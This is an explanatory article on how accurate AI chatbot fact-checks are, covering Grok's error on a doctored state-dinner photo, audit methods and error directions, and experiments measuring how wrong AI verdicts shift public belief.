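# What Wrong AI Fact-Checks Do to Public Belief

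## What an AI fact-check is and the ways it can be wrong

An AI fact-check is a language model's judgment of whether a claim, such as a headline, post, quotation or picture, is true. A language model is a program that learns to write text from very large amounts of it. The judgment, called the verdict, may be "true", "false", "mixed" or "unsure", and usually comes with a few sentences of explanation. Professional organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes were publishing verdicts years before people could ask chatbots for them. Since 2021, users of X, formerly Twitter, have also written Community Notes, short comments that X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. With a language model, anyone can ask about any claim and get an answer within a minute or so. Some of those answers are wrong, and the person who asked may well believe them.

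One example of an AI fact-check followed the state dinner that Donald Trump hosted at the White House for China's leader, Xi Jinping, on September 24, 2026. By the next morning, a photograph was circulating on X in which Elon Musk, on the far left of the table, seemed to balance silverware on a finger during Trump's toast. The scene was plausible because Musk had done much the same on video at a dinner with Trump in March 2025. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) asked Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs inside X, whether the picture was AI. Grok answered that it was real and gave the date, the hosts and the room. Novak then asked what Musk was doing and why he was holding the silverware like that, and Grok described a casual gesture. When Novak finally asked again whether the photo was real, Grok replied that it was sure.

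The photo was a fake, made by altering a picture that Kevin Dietsch had taken for Getty Images, where anyone could look up the original. The alteration had visibly warped the face of Apple's Tim Cook. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both identified the picture as fake, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence either way. The picture had no Community Note when Novak published.

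Grok's stated reason was that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event". Those details would also line up in any doctored copy of a genuine photograph, so Grok had in effect confirmed only that the dinner took place with these guests, which nobody doubted. This case involved one reporter and one picture, so it is evidence that such a failure happens, but not of how often.

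### The forms it takes

The most visible AI fact-checks are public replies. A user types "@grok is this true?" under a post, and the answer appears in the thread for everyone to read. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the twelve weeks after X built it into the site in March 2025. Four in five prompts were replies in an existing thread. Requests to verify a claim made up 17.8% of prompts, and general requests for information another 36.6%.

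Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked only at verification requests and studied 47,899 from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. About nine in ten of the answered requests concerned whether a stated fact was true, and only 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic, so the dinner photograph is not a typical case. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred to unnamed "reports" or searches, which leaves readers little to check.

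Only one person sees a private chatbot answer, so no bystander can object to it. It is also harder to study from outside. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studies such answers by asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about claims it will soon publish on. In 2026, the errors it found included a model that described AI-generated political banners as real and a model that described a fake council poster as official.

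A label appears beside a post or headline, where people see it without asking for it. Experimenters favour labels because they can control them closely. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, some participants saw political headlines with ChatGPT's verdict of "true", "false" or "unsure". *When an AI Says It Is False*, by Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), compared flags from an AI with flags from a human fact-checker, and varied whether the checker relied on evidence, relied on tell-tale features of fake news, or did not explain its method.

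AI software also drafts Community Notes, which X shows only if human raters approve them. Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact-Checking on Social Media* describes a three-month field test of one such system, which takes in text, images and video, searches the web and X, and then writes the note. Human raters do stop some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review found a bot-written note that placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", apparently failing to account for his second term. Raters kept that note off the site.

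Outsiders can count only the fact-check requests made in public. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted English-language requests on X to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI search service with its own bot there. Their latest figure, which Wack and Warren report, is 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025, or roughly 6,400 a day. An earlier version of the paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, gave 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and readers will still come across that number.

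The habit shows little sign of fading. Wack and Warren's 10% sample implies about 479,000 fact-check requests in the first two months of 2026, or about 8,100 a day. That count includes only requests to Grok that used one of four phrasings. The two studies count requests differently, so their totals can't be compared to calculate a growth rate.

### How a model reaches a verdict

A language model is trained to predict text, and in the process it learns much of what that text asserts. When asked whether a claim is true, it writes the answer that best fits the patterns it learned, without consulting a list of true statements. In an interview for Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, AI researcher Thanh Thi Nguyen compares such models to imitation machines rather than lie detectors, and notes that they may confidently make something up when information is thin or ambiguous.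 X warns users that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

Most fact-checking chatbots now run a search before answering. The system turns the question into queries, fetches pages, and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then writes a verdict from both. Grok searches posts on X as well as the web, according to the page *Grok* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

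Search helps an AI check claims about events after its training data ends, but the verdict then depends on what the search returns. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviewed claims about the 2026 war with Iran and found that Grok was sometimes right because it cited human fact-checkers, but sometimes failed to detect manipulated material. In October 2025, Grok wrongly dated genuine new protest footage to 2017, and That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI* traces the mistake to a proposed Community Note that raters had never approved.

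*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated, and concluded that even models with web search need curated context to be reliable. Today's models are much stronger, but they may still find no reliable sources on a claim that is only an hour old.

### Six cells

A claim is true or false, and a checker can call it true, call it false or fail to decide. Two of these six combinations are right.

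| | Verdict: "true" | Verdict: "false" | Verdict: "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Right | Wrong "false" verdict: readers drop a true belief, or never form it | Readers keep doubting something true, or start to |
| **Claim is false** | Wrong "true" verdict: readers take up a falsehood, or stop doubting one | Right | Readers miss a correction, and may take the hedge as a sign that there is something in the claim |

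The dinner photograph provides an example for every cell in the bottom row. If the claim is "this photograph is authentic", which is false, then Grok gave a wrong "true" verdict, ChatGPT and Gemini were right, and Copilot was unsure. An answer of "yes" or "real" can be assigned to a cell only once the claim is stated. If the post had claimed that a genuine picture was fake, "real" would have been a correct "false" verdict.

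Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a 2025 case that fits the top row. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted real photographs of National Guard troops, and both Grok and ChatGPT attributed them to another occasion. A wrong "false" verdict like this deprives people of real evidence and gives anyone who wants to dismiss that evidence a reason to do so. Grok later corrected itself, but people do not always give up a false belief after a correction.

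There is evidence for some of the harms in the table. DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's verdicts lowered belief in true headlines it had wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in dubious headlines on which it was unsure. Hedging when the system does not know may be safe for its operator, but readers do not necessarily treat a hedge as uninformative.

A "mixed" verdict is correct when a claim is partly right, but when the claim is plainly true or false, it leaves readers about where an unsure verdict would, so it belongs in the third column. Many verdicts fall in that column in practice. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok answered, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. The mixed category included non-committal answers.

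The same figures are the reason to take the top row seriously. Of the posts that got a plain verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true. Some of those verdicts are mistaken, but if they are even roughly right, about half of what people ask about is true, and each of those requests could get a wrong "false" verdict. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims they expect to debunk. In a dataset of 39 organisations that Wack and Warren analysed, only 8% of verdicts were "true". A tool that has done well on claims chosen by professionals has therefore had little testing on true claims, which make up about half of what users ask it to check.

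### Discernment

To tell whether a checker helps readers, we have to look at its effect on belief in both true and false claims. The usual measure is discernment, the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. Someone who believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 40 points. Someone who believes every headline, or none of them, scores zero.

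Suppose the first reader now uses a tool and afterward believes 20% of false headlines and 60% of true ones. Belief in falsehoods has fallen by a third, so the tool would look successful in a study that tested only false headlines. But discernment is still 40, because the reader has become more suspicious of all headlines and no better at telling true from false. Wack and Warren cite similar results from survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues, in which fact-checking, media literacy and coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information less credible.

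A little algebra shows where the 40 comes from. Suppose a "false" verdict lowers the share of people who believe a claim by *d* points whether the verdict is right or wrong, which is plausible when readers cannot tell the difference. Let the tool call a share *h* of false claims false, and a share *f* of true claims false. Belief in false claims then drops by *dh* and belief in true claims by *df*, so discernment changes by

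*d* × (*h* − *f*).

With *d* at 20 points, a tool that flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones adds 16 points. A tool that flags half of all claims at random adds none and produces the shift from 70 and 30 to 60 and 20. A more persuasive tool has a larger *d*, which multiplies the difference between *h* and *f*, so persuasion makes things worse if *f* is larger.

This leaves out "true" and "unsure" verdicts, which also move belief, and readers will not respond equally to every "false" verdict. But it shows why the share of false claims an AI catches is not enough to determine whether its fact-checks help people judge claims. DeVerna and colleagues found evidence for this. Their participants judged 40 headlines, half of them true, and ChatGPT's ability to identify the false ones did not reliably make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

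Discernment can also mislead, because it weighs true and false claims equally however many there are of each. Suppose the reader above sees 100 headlines, 90 of them true. Before using the tool, they judge 70 correctly (63 true ones believed, 7 false ones rejected). Afterwards they judge only 62 correctly, because the loss of belief in true headlines applies to nine times as many headlines as the improvement on false ones. With 50 of each, the total stays at 70. The same tool can therefore be harmless to people who use it only to check posts they doubt, which split about evenly between true and false by Grok's own verdicts, but harmful as a label on every headline in an ordinary news feed.

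## Measuring how often AI verdicts are wrong, and in which direction

An operator judging a fact-checking model needs to know how often it calls true claims false and how often it calls false claims true. A single accuracy figure combines the two error rates. Several of the best-known tests use only false claims, so they cannot measure how often a model calls true claims false.

### Running an audit

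An audit should start from questions that users actually ask. Wack and Warren had to retrieve the original posts and Grok's answers after the fact for their 10% sample of requests to Grok. When they collected the posts in August 2026, 11.5% had disappeared, and they recovered Grok's answer to only 75.3% of the queries. The language model that sorted the queries classified about a quarter as rhetorical or containing no question. An operator with its own logs can avoid losing most of the posts and answers by saving them on the day. It must still decide whether to count posts or queries, because a few viral posts can attract a large share of the questions.

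The audit should test the product that the public uses. *@Grok Is This True?* also tested Grok through its API, the channel programmers use to send questions to a model, and those versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Google described the opposite pattern after Full Fact tested Gemini through an API, saying that the models tested were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

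Chatbots' answers to the same question also vary, so each question should be asked several times. In the benchmark behind Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies.

At least three experts should then rate each claim independently, without seeing the model's verdict. They need the date of the model's answer, because a claim that nobody could verify then may be easy to check a few days later. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used roughly this method at Forum AI, an organisation that builds independent tests of AI systems. At least two fact-checking specialists rated each of about 300 claims, and a more senior expert settled disagreements.

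There were many disagreements to settle. The specialists scored 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Experts who sorted sources into types scored 0.83. Most disagreements about facts were over how strictly to read a claim. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported the word "most" in the claim that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy deficit in the UN Security Council.

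An operator should publish how often the experts disagree with one another beside the model's results, as a benchmark. If the experts agree with one another 60% of the time, a model that agrees with each expert 60% of the time does as well as they do by this measure.

NewsBench raters marked a claim "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted it and marked ambiguous claims "true", so a model that answers "unsure" about an ambiguous claim can never be scored as correct. An audit of verdicts instead needs a separate category for claims that the experts cannot settle, and it should keep those claims out of the six cells.

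The auditor then counts each of the six cells separately, including the unsure verdicts. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, has shown why the unsure verdicts matter. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of chatbot answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining answers were correct, and their share also rose, from 51% to 65%, as the chatbots stopped declining to answer. An operator who saw only the rise in false answers would conclude that the tools had simply got worse.

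The sample also needs enough true claims. Suppose an auditor has 188 posts, half of them true, and the model calls 10% of the true ones false. The margin of error on that 10% is about six points either way. Cutting it to two points would take about 860 true posts.

### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared Grok with professional fact-checkers. In the September 2026 version of their study, which Wack and Warren cite, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and reported 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among fact-checkers. Grok looks clearly worse than a human fact-checker in the earlier figures, but the newer gap of 1.4 points is too small to distinguish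 from zero with 188 posts.

Neither pair of figures gives Grok's accuracy. To see how loose the connection is, suppose each fact-checker picks the right category 75% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers would then agree on

0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59.4%

of posts, almost exactly the observed figure. A model that never made a mistake would agree with these fact-checkers only 75% of the time. Grok's 57.9% would correspond to an accuracy of about 73%. Under the same assumptions, at least two of the three fact-checkers would pick the right category on 84% of posts, which is a good reason to hire three.

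Real errors are not independent, though. Fact-checkers who rely on the same mistaken news report will agree and all be wrong, in which case their accuracy is lower than 75%. Grok may have drawn on that report too. A model that wrongly calls 20 true posts false can also get the same agreement score as one that wrongly calls 20 false posts true, so the score doesn't show the direction of the errors.

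Comparing two models has the same weakness, but their contradictions set a minimum error rate. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must be wrong each time they contradict each other, so the worse of the two was wrong on at least 6.8% of the posts. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, since this minimum leaves out errors that both bots made. These percentages come from the earlier version of the study.

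Wack and Warren got a result more favorable to Grok when they asked a Perplexity model about the central claims of posts that Grok had judged. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These percentages exclude claims that Perplexity could not resolve or called mixed. Including those claims lowers the figures to 74.5% and 71%.

This check gives some evidence about the direction of Grok's errors. Perplexity disputed slightly more of Grok's "false" verdicts than of its "true" ones, which is weak evidence that wrong "false" verdicts are at least as common as wrong "true" verdicts. Of the posts Grok had called mixed, Perplexity could resolve 167, and it found the central claim accurate in 100 of them. If Perplexity is right about most of those 100, many of Grok's mixed verdicts leave readers doubting something true.

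### Tests that use only false claims

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. A larger test that summer, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had a better result. It covered 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as "why did this happen?" They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

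The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all right. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the worst failure, not challenging the narrative at all, occurred in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%). The equivalent failure for search engines, a first page whose only relevant links repeated the falsehood, occurred in 18 of 120 searches (15%).

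That leaves roughly thirty chatbot answers that were partly right. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did the answer mention that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. A reader who stops after two paragraphs has been misled, so an auditor should score the opening of an answer separately from the whole.

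The AI summaries that search engines put above their links did worse than the links. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the narrative. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk it, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers included useful context. The first point is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users meet such errors. A more serious limitation is that every narrative was false, so a chatbot that dismissed everything as propaganda would have had a perfect score.

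Wilde and colleagues tested models current in May 2026 on a much wider range of news questions, 3,135 in all. The share of answers with at least one false claim was 8.9% for GPT-5.5, 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% for Grok 4.3. On election questions, the share was nearly 36% across the four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

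These percentages are not rates of wrong verdicts, because an answer can reach the right verdict and still get a date wrong. An average answer contained between 11 and 19 checkable claims, and for every model, fewer than one claim in twenty was false. The ranking is also less certain than the precise percentages suggest, because Forum AI used an AI judge to find the errors. The judge tended to mark as false claims that the experts had accepted, though a later review found that many of those flags were defensible. It ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed mistakes that GPT-5.5 makes.

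### Breaking news and images

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's reports from six BBC regional services. Even though the BBC had reported the events only hours earlier, the best chatbots exceeded 90% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer without options to choose from. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which summarises the same study, accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. That sharp drop is worrying for fact-checking because a slightly wrong premise is often what the user wants checked.

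The BBC had already established the facts in those questions. Chatbots do worse when a picture or video spreads before anyone has examined it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes one such case from June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv. The video drew more than 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 requests about it. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport. Sometimes Grok confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. An auditor who asked only once would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing these errors.

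The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times but still sometimes called the video real. Grok also accepted another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, based on genuine reports of strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Grok later made the same mistake with the dinner photograph.

Grok's answers were more cautious about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of them, and in each one Grok responded that it could not verify the claim.

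Newer models still make errors with pictures. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its 2026 trial. Of the 33 made before it had published its own fact-check, 27 concerned a picture or video. Most were wrong "true" verdicts on fake or miscaptioned material, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, which could make a picture much harder to assess.

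Full Fact found some less dramatic errors in its ten-week benchmark. Chatbots presented old information as current and gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

### Evidence and reasoning

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 models on PolitiFact's claims, which suggests that evidence does more than better reasoning to fix these problems. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model was correct when it chose that rating with how often it chose that rating when PolitiFact had. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

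Without outside help, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common. Reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources, even though the answers were online. The researchers built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checks and gave each model the most relevant ones. The best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

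That is a large improvement, but the summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict. The result shows that a model can apply a good fact-check when given one, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a claim that no professional has checked.

Morgan Wack and other researchers have measured something closer to that, in work that Abu-Fadel describes. On topics with little credible coverage, models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. The two groups of narratives may differ in other ways, so the missing fact-checks may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor should record whether a fact-check already existed when the model answered, and report error rates for the two groups separately. Otherwise a sample full of old, well-known hoaxes will overstate how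 well the tool handles new ones.

### Base rates

How far a reader should trust a particular verdict depends on how many of the claims are true, as well as on the tool's error rates. For example, a tool might call 10% of true posts false and 5% of false posts true, and always answer either true or false. Here is what it would do with 1,000 posts in two settings.

| | 500 posts are true | 900 posts are true |
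|---|---|---|
| True posts called true | 450 | 810 |
| True posts called false | 50 | 90 |
| False posts called false | 475 | 95 |
| False posts called true | 25 | 5 |
| "False" verdicts that are wrong | 50 of 525 (9.5%) | 90 of 185 (49%) |
| "True" verdicts that are wrong | 25 of 475 (5.3%) | 5 of 815 (0.6%) |

The tool's overall accuracy hardly changes, at 92.5% in one setting and 90.5% in the other. But its "false" verdicts go from mostly reliable to little better than a coin toss, because there are now far more true posts for it to get wrong and far fewer false ones for it to catch. If *t* is the share of posts that are true, and *f* and *h* are again the shares of true and false posts that the tool calls false, the share of its "false" verdicts that are wrong is

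*tf* / (*tf* + (1 − *t*)*h*).

The left-hand column resembles the posts people ask Grok about, and the right-hand column resembles an ordinary feed in which the tool labels every post. In the ordinary feed, the operator would have to cut the error rate on true posts from 10% to about 1.1% to bring the share of "false" verdicts that are wrong back down to 9.5%.

The error rates themselves may change between settings. A feed contains many true posts that nobody would think to question, and the tool may rarely get those wrong, so 49% could be too high. An operator can find out only by auditing a sample from the feed itself, and a small sample will give only a rough estimate. In the earlier example with 94 true posts, the six-point margin on the 10% error rate means that between 27% and 60% of the tool's "false" verdicts could be wrong.

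## Estimating how far a wrong verdict moves belief

An operator can use an audit to find out how many verdicts are wrong, but the harm also depends on how many readers change their minds because of each wrong verdict. DeVerna and colleagues measured this directly in an experiment with 2,159 US adults, published in 2024.

Everyone saw the same 40 headlines, half favouring Democrats and half favouring Republicans. The 20 true ones came from outlets such as CNN, Fox News and the *New York Times*, and the 20 false ones from the fact-checking site Snopes. A belief group of 1,049 people said whether they believed each headline, and a sharing group of 1,110 said whether they would consider sharing it. The researchers asked each group only one question because thinking about accuracy changes what people are willing to share.

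Each group had four conditions. Control participants saw only the headlines. In the "forced" condition, ChatGPT's answer appeared under every headline, and in the "optional" condition people could click to see it. The remaining participants saw fact checks written by a person.

The researchers had collected ChatGPT's answers on a single day in January 2023, when the website ran GPT-3.5 without web search. They gave it each headline once and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on the other 13.

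In the belief group, discernment was 4.50 points lower with forced ChatGPT answers than in the control condition. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 10.04 points to a gain of 0.90, so the drop could be due to chance. But any benefit is probably small, which is a poor result for a tool that correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. Compared with the control condition, discernment was only 0.27 points lower in the optional condition and 18.06 points higher with the human fact checks.

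### Adding up the cells

DeVerna and colleagues then compared the forced and control conditions for each combination of headline and verdict. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 percentage points (confidence interval 6.89 to 18.67), or about one reader in eight. When ChatGPT's verdict on a false headline was "unsure", belief in it rose by 9.12 points (1.69 to 16.35).

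To estimate the effect on discernment, we multiply each change by the share of headlines it applies to. The AI wrongly called 20% of the true headlines false, which lowered discernment by 0.20 × 12.75 = 2.55 points. It was unsure about 10% of the false headlines, which reduced it by another 0.10 × 9.12 = 0.91 points. Together, these account for 3.46 of the 4.50 points.

The other verdicts also moved belief, so we can't conclude that these two kinds of error explain three-quarters of the drop. The table below includes all five cells and uses the researchers' estimates adjusted for age and education, which differ slightly from the raw figures above.

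| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 of 20 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 of 20 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called false | 4 of 20 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, called false | 18 of 20 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 of 20 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −4.5 |

The largest single loss comes from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly labeled false. Belief in them should have fallen but rose slightly. The researchers left this rise out of their main results because the raw data did not clearly confirm it, and it may be noise. Even so, there is no sign that the correct verdicts lowered belief.

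This invalidates the formula *d* × (*h* − *f*) from the first section, which assumed that a "false" verdict lowers belief by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. With *d* at 12.75 points, *h* at 90% and *f* at 20%, it predicts a gain of 8.9 points.

The choice of false headlines is probably part of the reason. Many were satire, such as "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers", and people inclined to doubt them probably did so without a fact check. The human fact checks, which stated outright that these headlines were false, lowered belief in them by only about 2.4 points. The true headlines were ordinary news, so belief in them had further to fall.

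When ChatGPT wrongly called true headlines false, people's willingness to share them did not detectably fall. Willingness to share rose by 11.09 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called true, and by 9.77 points for false headlines on which it gave an unsure verdict.

### Six headlines

The two harmful cells contain only six headlines. The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false all concerned Donald Trump: a delayed merger with his media company, the dangers of "Trump-Prosecution Syndrome", his pledge to pardon some January 6 rioters, and his claim that Joe Biden had dementia. People have strong views about Trump, so a verdict on a tax bill or a flood might change their beliefs more or less. The confidence intervals describe variation among participants, so we can't use them to estimate what would have happened with other headlines.

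These four answers were also fairly mild. On the pardons and the dementia claim, ChatGPT wrote that Trump had made no such recent statement "as of my knowledge cutoff in 2021". A careful reader could see that this had no bearing on a headline from 2022. If answers like these lowered belief by 12.75 points, an answer that opens with a flat "False" could well lower it more.

The evidence on unsure verdicts is even more limited, because it comes from two satirical headlines. One claimed that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members, and the other claimed that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for "being too Mexican". ChatGPT began its answer about Taco Bell by saying it was possible that someone with racist views might want this. Readers may have been influenced more by this argument that the story was plausible than by the uncertainty. ChatGPT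 also hedged on 13 true headlines, often with the same phrase, "it is possible that", and belief in those headlines barely changed.

ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so no participant saw a wrong "true" verdict. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how far an error like Grok's with the dinner photograph moves belief.

### The human fact checks

AI fact checks produced a loss of 4.50 points and human ones a gain of 18.06, but the two sets of checks also differed in accuracy. All 40 human checks were correct, because the researchers already knew which headlines were true, while ChatGPT's verdict was right on only 21. The gap therefore can't be attributed to who wrote the checks alone, and the comparison can't show how people would respond to a human's mistake.

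The human checks were also clearer. Each first said whether the claim was true or false, then described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable. DeVerna and colleagues told participants that they would see fact-checking information, but not that a person had written it.

The human condition also has a timing problem. The researchers added it at the request of reviewers and ran it between March and June 2024, a year after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the control group. By 2024, some participants may have learned from the news that the true headlines from 2022 were true, which would have raised belief in them with or without a fact check.

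### People who chose to look

In the optional condition, people in the belief group opened ChatGPT's answer for 21.6 of the 40 headlines on average. About half opened nearly all the answers, and the rest opened only a few. Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false was 29 points higher among people who opened the answer than among those who did not.

This is not good evidence that the answers backfired, because people chose when to look at them. They may have looked more often when they already believed the headline, perhaps hoping for confirmation. The 0.27-point difference reported above is the fair comparison, since it compares everyone in the optional condition with everyone in the control condition, and people were assigned to the two at random.

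The result still matters to operators, because most people who use a fact-checking chatbot have chosen to ask it. Comparisons of users with non-users in usage logs will have the same problem, and could make a useful tool look harmful or the reverse.

### What depends on the old model

The mix of verdicts in this experiment is out of date. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021 and the true headlines dated from August and September 2022, so the data couldn't cover most of the events. A model with web search would find many of these stories. If a newer tool labeled 5% of true headlines false instead of 20%, and each wrong verdict still lowered belief in a true headline by 12.75 points, the loss of discernment from that error would shrink from 2.55 points to 0.64.

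Forcing the old model to choose "true" or "false" would have made things worse. When the researchers did this with GPT-3.5 in 2024, using the same headlines, it called 13 of the 20 true headlines false and two of the 20 false ones true. No participants saw these answers, but if each wrong "false" verdict lowered belief in its headline by 12.75 points, the 13 would have lowered discernment by about 8.3 points, averaged over the 20 true headlines.

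Readers' responses to a wrong verdict should depend less on the model, but they may also have changed since March 2023. Participants then had just read an introduction warning them that ChatGPT was not perfect. People who now use chatbots every day may trust them more, or may have learned to doubt them.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison for judging whether the size of the effect is unusual. It pooled ten datasets on people who received AI advice, including this experiment's belief group and several studies of medical diagnosis. When people were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 80% of the time. If 64% of readers would otherwise believe a true headline and a fifth of them stopped believing it, belief would fall by about 13 points, much as it did here. People also resisted good advice, switching only 34% of the time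 when they were wrong and the AI was right.

### A newer model with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The 705 US participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated it again. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and both also cited fact-checking sites where possible. In the first study, participants used both chatbots, and in the second, they picked one.

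The chatbots gave the right verdict on 85–91% of false headlines and 80–91% of true ones. They made enough mistakes that all six cells have data, including the one that was empty in the earlier experiment. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
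| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust by about a quarter of the scale from complete distrust to complete trust. It lowered trust slightly more than a correct "false" verdict did, so the formula's assumption of equal effects holds fairly well here. On a true headline, one wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as one correct verdict raised it.

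Wrong "true" verdicts moved trust only a quarter to a half as far as wrong "false" ones. Readers may find it easier to accept a new reason for doubt than to start trusting a story that seems suspicious. The headlines could also explain the difference, because the errors occurred naturally rather than being assigned at random. A false headline that a chatbot with web access rates as true is unlikely to be typical.

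No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, so part of each change may come from participants thinking about a headline for longer or guessing what the researchers wanted. But a general drift in the ratings would not explain why correct and incorrect verdicts had opposite effects.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped people when ChatGPT had not. The chatbots were set up for fact-checking and could search the web, the headlines were all recent, and people could ask follow-up questions instead of reading a screenshot. The first reason probably matters most because it changed how often the verdicts were right.

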